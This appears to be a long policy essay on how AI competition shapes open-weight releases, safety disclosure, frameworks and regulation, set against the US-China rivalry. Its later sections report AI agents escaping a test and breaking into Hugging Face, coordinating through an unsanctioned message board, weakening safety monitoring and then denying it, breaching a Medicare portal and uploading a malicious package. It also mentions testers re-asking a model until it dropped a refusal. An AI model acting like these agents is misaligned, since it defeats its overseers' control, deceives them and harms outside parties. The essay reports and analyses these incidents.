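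Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in his speech, Xi followed his point about openness with one about keeping AI secure and controllable. The speech was therefore not an order to open everything, and Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

By mid-October there were signs of another pause. Lambert asked why Moonshot AI had released nothing major since July and Z.ai nothing major since August. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Z.ai's gap of about two months was too short to show a change in policy. Alibaba is therefore the clearest case of a Chinese developer that stopped releasing its best weights, and it had resumed doing so by late 2026.

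Chinese developers may instead keep publishing weights and charge for some uses of them. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts these developers could charge cloud companies for hosting their models. Meta's licence for Spark already allows for this. If the practice spreads, "open-weight" will still mean that anyone can download a model, but people will be able to infer less from the term about what they may do with it.

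### The national argument for opening

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about helping American developers move faster, but one passage gives official support to open models. According to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, the administration considers them strategically valuable for innovation, academic research and adoption around the world.

Some of the reasons in the passage are unrelated to rivalry, such as freeing start-ups from dependence on a single supplier and keeping sensitive data in-house. The national reason is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and the administration wants those standards to be American. The plan lets each developer decide whether to release its weights, and has the government make openness easier, for example by giving start-ups and academics better access to computing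 power.

A year later, Chinese models were much closer to becoming the standard. Alibaba's had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, ahead of Meta's and Google's, according to Rai (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* says Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and had overtaken American ones for the first time. Download counts leave out closed models, so they are weak evidence of who leads in AI use overall. Lambert estimates that more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one if Meta and the American start-up Reflection AI had not released theirs in October.

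Zuckerberg made his own version of the argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta published on 10 August, the day it released Glimmer. He wrote that the leading AI systems should carry American values, and that the best way to achieve this was to distribute American systems widely. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models because, he argued, they would leave Americans with worse AI. He wanted the government to relax the limits on training data and protect distillation, so that American open models could win on quality. He also promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new division was operating.

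These proposals would all help Meta. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open models, but told the Associated Press that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported that he wanted support for open AI beyond corporate interests.

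Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes a plan that depends less on one company. The government would set standards for performance and safety and promise tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to American developers whose open models meet them. Federal agencies would also favour such models where they need to adapt them or run them privately, and the leading closed developers could sell other American companies the right to distil their models. The plan addresses a weakness in the national case for open models. If a good model is worth more closed, as in the table above, appeals to patriotism will persuade few companies to open it, but they might do so for money.

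Some evidence suggests that American open models would find users. Lambert has repeatedly found that people adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even though the Chinese models are usually released first.

Chinese state media make the same argument in favour of China. Xinhua contrasts China's open models with a closed Western approach that, in its account, lets a few companies and countries monopolise the benefits of AI.

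### The national argument for closing

Open weights are also available to a country's rivals and to criminals. A Chinese developer can study an American open model, distil it or build on it, and so can a gang that wants to break into computer systems. The model's original developer cannot see what they are doing with it.

If the most capable models are closed, companies and governments can use them to find and fix security weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

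The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main simulation, a model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

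AISI trusts the network result less because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. No one was defending those networks, so a model that does well on them might fail against a company with a good security team. The researchers did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it was. But the comparison leaves out two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and open models could take longer to match those.

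A later test suggests that they might. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI tested in July, sometimes refused, but the researchers got past this by asking again. A long attack on a simulated network using V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with $85 using Claude Opus 4.5.

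Open models also help defenders. During the summer, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but switched to a Chinese open-weight model because they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep such abilities from criminals elsewhere once similar models were freely available.

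Stoica's point, like OpenAI's similar one about gpt-oss, is strong for a model like Muse Spark Open, which Lambert ranks below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It would be a weak defence of releasing the weights of Wonder, or of any other model well ahead of the best open ones. If a leading developer released its best weights at launch, defenders would lose the months of lead time they now have.

Zuckerberg's essay has a similar problem. He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He also supported export controls on chips to slow foreign developers down. If a short lead matters that much, giving away the best American weights would sacrifice a valuable advantage to win users abroad. One answer, from his 2024 letter, is that China would probably steal closed models anyway, but in that case keeping Wonder closed would not protect much either.

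### When the same argument supports both

For Meta, as for OpenAI, the contest with China is a reason both to release a model and to keep it closed. Which reason is stronger depends mainly on how much better the model is than the ones people can already download and how many users it would win.

The national argument doesn't explain what Meta did either. The Action Plan was already nine months old when Meta closed Muse Spark, and the case for American open models had, if anything, become stronger as Chinese ones improved. Meta reopened in August under the same administration and the same plan. The difference was that it had a newer model on the way. The October release can't have been a reaction to Western competitors either, because Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had said in August that the company was preparing to open Spark 1.2. Lambert does note that Meta got its weights out before Reflection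 AI and the French company Mistral did.

Chinese competition may have played a larger part, since Zuckerberg was openly worried about foreign leadership in open models. But he gave his reasons in a public essay that also asked the government for favours, so they are weaker evidence than an internal record would be. In each case, Meta could make a national argument that suited its business. It gave up little by opening Spark, and keeping Wonder closed protected both an American lead and a product. There would be stronger evidence if a developer opened a model it could have sold at a large profit and gave the contest with China as its reason, but none of the companies discussed here has done that.

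The argument for American open models can be compatible with cooperation with China. Hedlin thinks the United States should share methods for making open models safer with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects the two governments to agree on rules more easily if both have strong open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If the United States proposed limits on open weights without having strong open models of its own, China could reasonably suspect that the aim was to hold back Chinese developers.

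## What rival developers publish about safety

A developer can publish a model's weights and still tell the public very little about whether the model is safe. Competition might lead developers to disclose that too. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who know the quality of their products will disclose it even when no law requires them to, because customers draw conclusions from silence. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains this reasoning, which economists call "unravelling".

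### The unravelling argument

In a simple example, five developers have models that score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 for safety. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay more for safer models. They know the five scores but not which developer has which score, so they assume that any developer that stays silent has the average score of all the silent developers.

| Round | Scores of the silent developers | What buyers assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
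|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | The developers at 70 and 90 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | The developer at 50 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 20 | The developer at 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each of these developers publishes its safety score because buyers would otherwise think it less safe than it is, so none of them needs to value openness. Eventually only the least safe developer stays silent, and buyers can still work out its score.

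The result depends on publishing doing little harm to the developer. Suppose it does harm equivalent to losing 25 points, because rivals learn something useful from the evidence. The developer at 90 still publishes, since buyers would otherwise assume it was at 50. The average of the other four is then 40, so the developer at 70 also publishes. But the remaining three average 30, so the developer at 50 would gain only 20 points by publishing. It stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from the developer at 10. If the harm were equivalent to 45 points, no developer would publish, because even the one at 90 would gain only 40.

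Buyers who care less about safety have the same effect. If they will pay only half as much for each point of safety, the developer at 90 gains the equivalent of 20 points in the first round. That is less than a cost of 25, so all five developers stay silent.

AI developers can easily post a test result on a website, but the details that would make it convincing can show competitors how a model works or how good the next one is. The most advanced developer probably has the most to lose by publishing these details, even though it should be the first to publish if it is also the safest.

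Developers also have difficulty proving that their models are safe. Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's safety tests, as Wan and colleagues found for their Transparency Index, so a careless company can describe itself in much the same words as a careful one. Developers may not know how dangerous their own models are either, because tests for dangerous abilities are still crude and a company can decide not to run one. When a company publishes no result, buyers cannot be sure whether the model did badly on the test or was never tested.

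The assumption that buyers care is perhaps the weakest. A bank has good reason to ask whether a chatbot leaks customer data, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help someone else build a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be the bank's customers. A company may also keep quiet because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, as the title of *Silence is Safest* suggests. For example, a report that a model is very good at hacking could attract a defence ministry but alarm a regulator.

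### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough picture of what developers disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary. A 2023 paper of the same name introduced it to bring data to a muddled debate. The researchers use the available evidence to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and award one point for each yes. A company earns the point for disclosing information, even if the information is unflattering.

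| Edition | Companies | Average | Lowest and highest scores | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Amazon 12, Meta 54 | Public documents; companies could contest their scores |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Adept 33, the BigCode project 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Midjourney and xAI 14, IBM 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six |

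The 2025 average is 40 in the paper by Wan and colleagues, but 41 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The 21-point rise between the first two editions looks like unravelling, and part of it was certainly real. In their 2024 reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. But they did so because researchers had asked them to, after an embarrassing ranking in the press. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes asking 19 developers, 14 of which agreed to take part. The other five got no score and were probably not the most open, so the average of 58 overstates the industry's openness. In 2025 the researchers also scored companies that declined to take part. Some of the fall to 40 therefore comes from including those companies, and some from new and harder questions.

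Developers can publish almost all of this information. In 2024, there were 96 questions out of 100 on which at least one developer earned a point, and 89 on which two or more did. When a company withholds an answer, a competitor has usually disclosed its own.

Five large rivals appear in all three editions: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The gap between the most and least open of them shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon's rise from 12 to 39 fits the unravelling argument, in which laggards catch up with the leader, but Meta's fall from 54 to 31 does not. The overall pattern fits Wan and colleagues' suspicion that the biggest companies only want to avoid standing out.

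Stanford HAI concludes from the 2025 results that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The 81-point gap between IBM and xAI supports that. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mostly to other businesses. One would expect such buyers to care about transparency, because they often have to satisfy auditors and regulators of their own.

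The index is a crude way to judge safety because it gives a disclosure about energy use the same weight as one about biological weapons. Safety frameworks, outside reviews and incident reports are more relevant.

### Frameworks and the "race to the top"

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were and attached a set of required protections, an "AI Safety Level", to each step. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next step, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

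OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised not to release a model whose remaining risk it rated above "medium", and not to continue developing one it rated "critical". Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had published such policies, according to *Updates* from the evaluation group METR.

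Anthropic had hoped for something like this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the idea a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic shows a responsible practice is possible, and that market-like forces then make other companies adopt it. His main example is hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

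This would address one weakness in the unravelling argument, which is that customers may not care much about catastrophic risks. Some of the engineers whom every developer wants to hire do care, and they are hard to fool for long because they will soon see the company from the inside. Amodei doesn't name a company or a practice, though, and he has an obvious interest in the story being true.

The dates fit his account only for the first few frameworks. In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was working on a similar one. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, so OpenAI had another reason to write one. Governments had even more influence on the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the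 next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's list is dated two days before that summit opened. These documents may well be based on Anthropic's, but a public promise with a deadline explains their timing better than a fear of losing recruits.

Two more recent events are closer to what Amodei describes. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported the same kind of three-week exercise at OpenAI. Between the two reports, however, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the company a strong reason, apart from Anthropic's example, to have its monitoring checked.

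### Promises that depend on competitors

As more developers adopted safety frameworks, provisions for relaxing them also became more common. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

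Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published similar clauses before OpenAI did. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

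Such clauses have a reasonable defence. A company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to lose the whole market, and "we will if you will" can be the start of an agreement. But if one developer drops a safeguard, each of the others can say that its own now achieves less and use that as a reason to drop it too, much as teams in formal models of a race skimp on precautions to keep up. The requirement to announce any change gives outsiders a chance to object, but it does not stop developers from following each other in dropping safeguards.

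Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Firstpost reports that the company cited heightened competition and weak regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reports that Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

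Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also has a section on redactions and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The July 2026 version was the fourth update since February. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and marks the changes in most of them, so outsiders can at least track the revisions.

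The case for dropping the pledge is that a pause by one company would not make the world much safer if the others carried on. By pausing, the most careful developer would lose its influence over how the industry behaves, and perhaps the staff and revenue its safety research depends on. Anthropic might also not have kept the pledge, in which case dropping it was more honest.

Critics reply that the pledge was only going to matter once it became hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he liked the emphasis on reporting risks, but worried that without a fixed trigger, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

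Anthropic's explanation is also a problem for the idea of a race to the top. The company said that after two and a half years, competitors were still "blazing ahead". They had copied the form of its policy, but competition had not made them accept a binding pause, and it eventually pushed Anthropic away from one. This evidence is unusually direct because the people who made the decision named competition as a cause at the time. However, they had some reason to prefer that explanation to a less flattering one, such as revenue.

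Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

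The delay weakens the claim that acting alone is pointless, but it does not restore the old pledge, because waiting once does not bind a company to wait again. It does not seem to have frightened investors, since Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because they may have been relieved that the delay was short or impressed by a model that seemed to need a delay.

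### OpenAI's reports of its own failures

OpenAI published a great deal of bad news in the autumn of 2026, whereas in the simple unravelling argument companies with good news disclose first. The disclosures followed the break-in at Hugging Face that July. In a letter to the minister for AI, the science committee of the UK's House of Commons (2026) described how several OpenAI agents had got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The committee asked whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate.

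By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. On 20 October the company added two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

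Because these cases were published, rival developers can look for the same behaviour in their own agents, and customers can decide what not to let an agent touch. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Gangwar mentions one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public software library for the Python programming language.

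It is harder to say how much competition had to do with it. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face was free to disclose it. Legislators were paying attention after that, and METR's president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate at the end of September. A company that expects investigators to find its other incidents has good reason to publish them first, even if no rival has published anything.

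Publishing the cases may still have had a commercial benefit. If buyers believe that every developer's agents sometimes misbehave, a company that reports misbehavior looks vigilant, and its silent rivals look careless or secretive. This is unravelling applied to bad news, and it works only if buyers reason this way. Buyers who only count incidents will conclude that a developer with 19 published cases is more dangerous than one with none, even if the second never looked. That gives developers a reason to monitor their agents less closely.

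Voluntary reporting also lets the company choose when to report. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic and its redactions

The clearest example of competition limiting what the public can learn about safety came on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had given METR unusually deep access to its internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build better models could soon improve them faster than anyone can test them.

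In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had seen measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models and the company's forecasts, and had interviewed staff.

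METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

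Without METR's access, outsiders could reasonably have misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that it had not changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models show that it had.

But readers now have to take a good deal on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Other experts would be most useful here, but they can't see the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, so the public can't judge how long the trend is likely to last.

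METR's earlier reviews suggest that outside scrutiny makes a difference. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and badly framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published this review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,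 not on what it had observed from current models.

In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a request from the British Parliament's business committee for the unredacted report, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that her reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

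Anthropic's reason is only partly commercial. If faster AI progress is dangerous, showing competitors how to achieve it would add to the danger, and a developer with no interest in profit might redact the same passages. Byrne's request separates this concern from a general preference for secrecy, because a confidential copy for a committee of MPs would help competitors only if somebody leaked it. If Anthropic refused that request as well, it would need another explanation, such as doubts about Parliament's security.

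Despite competition, Anthropic has opened itself to some outside scrutiny. No law required it to let METR in, and doing so carried some risk, since METR was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion and did. In September Anthropic also promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Yet three days before that report, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Anthropic has been most open with evaluators whose agreements let it control what they publish. Those evaluators can check its claims, which supplies some of the proof that the unravelling argument needs. How much everyone else sees still depends on how much disclosure would help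 rivals.

### Disclosure required by law

If companies publish too little because publishing helps their competitors, the obvious remedy is to require all of them to publish. California's SB 53 partly does this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

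| | What developers have done voluntarily | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Most leading Western developers publish one | Publish one and follow it |
| Changes to the framework | Anthropic publishes old versions; OpenAI promised to announce changes made because of a rival | Publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Test results | Varying detail | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments when releasing a new frontier model, and say how far outsiders took part |
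| Incidents | OpenAI published cases, some of them months later | Report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Secrets | The developer decides, or negotiates with its evaluator | Redaction allowed for trade secrets and security, if the developer describes what it removed and why |

GovAI notes that developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This influence on legislation may be the most lasting effect of the race to the top. Developers had shown that they could write such documents and stay in business, so lawmakers could require them without inventing a new kind of rule.

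A legal duty deals best with the problem of indifferent buyers, because a company has to publish its framework whether or not customers would pay for one. The duty also somewhat reduces the competitive disadvantage of disclosure, since every large rival has to reveal the same kinds of information. A rule that only required companies to publish what they knew could discourage them from running tests. SB 53 reduces this danger by requiring developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and then do what they described, although they still design the tests themselves.

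SB 53 does less to make developers' claims checkable. Developers can be fined for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no outside auditor has to check what they publish. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies that may earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The law also penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes vague commitments safer to publish than strict ones and gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but it cited competition as its reason, and there is no public evidence that the law was the cause.

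SB 53's incident rules cover only deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of deception by a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because its direct effects were minor. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to qualifying, but a company could argue that persistence by a badly instructed agent is not deception. Incident reports under SB 53 also go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The public has therefore probably learned more from OpenAI's voluntary reports than it would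 have through the law.

When competition deters developers from publishing, confidential reporting can inform officials without informing competitors. Large developers must regularly send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. Those are the models whose acceleration METR was studying, but a summary would not let officials check METR's reasoning. Byrne wants something similar for MPs, though he is asking for the full evidence. SB 53 would also have allowed most of Anthropic's redactions in a document it covers, provided that the developer described what it had removed.

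Amodei now wants the law to go further. His November essay proposes federal rules on risk assessment, testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside each company, as well as limits on the speed of AI development. In September he had committed Anthropic to the embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at its rivals. According to Amodei, a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI has also backed slowing frontier development, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic would gain commercially if its competitors had to take on a burden it had already accepted. But its request also makes economic sense, since a developer that fears helping its rivals can reveal more when they have to do the same.

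## The argument that regulation would let China win

A law such as SB 53 imposes the same duties on large American developers, but it does little to constrain developers in China. Opponents of regulation have argued for years that American rules would therefore slow American companies and let China win. If competition between the two countries does crowd out work on safety, this argument is one of the most likely ways it would happen.

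### Who has told the story of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. According to a Transformer article based on their study, American fears of losing the race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. People with very different aims soon took up the idea of a race.

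| When | Who | Audience | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | The Senate, after a privacy scandal at Facebook | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google | The federal government | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more research money and tighter export controls |
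| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Californians | The defeat of SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI | President Trump, through a full-page newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta | Facebook users and television viewers | No patchwork of state AI laws |

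People who believe the United States is in an AI race with China have supported very different policies. Biden's officials concluded that the United States should keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, David Sacks concluded that it should sell its technology as widely as possible, so that the world runs on American systems. Schmidt's commission wanted the government to do more, while Zuckerberg wanted it to do less. The race is a reason not to regulate only if regulation would make the United States lose.

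The focus on China was also partly a choice. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 were at first about how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, then narrowed to the danger that China would misuse it or reach human-level AI first.

Many of the people who said the US was in an AI race with China stood to gain from saying so. Scale AI and the software company Palantir both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2017, Altman warned that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AI. One official who looked into the warning concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing a vital asset for American AI companies.

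But people can honestly believe an argument that makes them money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started a fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That looks self-interested, but someone who believed his forecast would do the same. In a June 2026 discussion at Brookings, a speaker named Edelman said Americans rely too much on the idea of a race because it is simple, but accepted that some people on both sides really do see one.

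Transformer discloses that it is connected to this history too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy. People's motives for making an argument don't show whether it is correct or whether it changed a decision.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks before release and to keep the ability to shut them down. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which asked Californians to contact their representatives in the state assembly and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

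The campaign was aimed at the legislature, which passed the bill anyway in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, but he did not give China as a reason. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security".

China may have been an unstated reason for the governor's veto, but any of several other reasons could explain it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and California's economy depends heavily on such companies. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would harm universities and open models.

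Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in September 2025 also counts against China as the main cause of his 2024 veto. He signed it eight months after DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese competition look far more serious. If fear of China had decided the veto, he should have been even less willing to sign a safety law in 2025. The decisions differed because SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure and leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and outside audits.

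### OpenAI's proposals and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the administration asked the public for suggestions. OpenAI's March response mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, connects every proposal to the US-China rivalry.

One of those proposals was about state laws. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that they could hinder the country's competitiveness and "undermine" its national security. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also wrote about keeping America dominant, but it wanted the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, which shows that a company can accept the idea of a race and still ask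 for some oversight.

The administration published the plan in July, with "Winning the Race" on its cover. CIO Dive counted more than 90 actions in it on infrastructure, innovation, and international diplomacy and security. OpenAI got much, but not all, of what it had asked for.

| What OpenAI asked for, citing China | What the plan did |
|---|---|
| Faster construction of data centres | Sped up permits for AI infrastructure |
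| More use of AI in government | Sped up government purchases, especially by the Pentagon |
| Relief from state AI laws | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, but could not override those rules |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | Nothing, though Trump spoke in favour of the idea at the launch |

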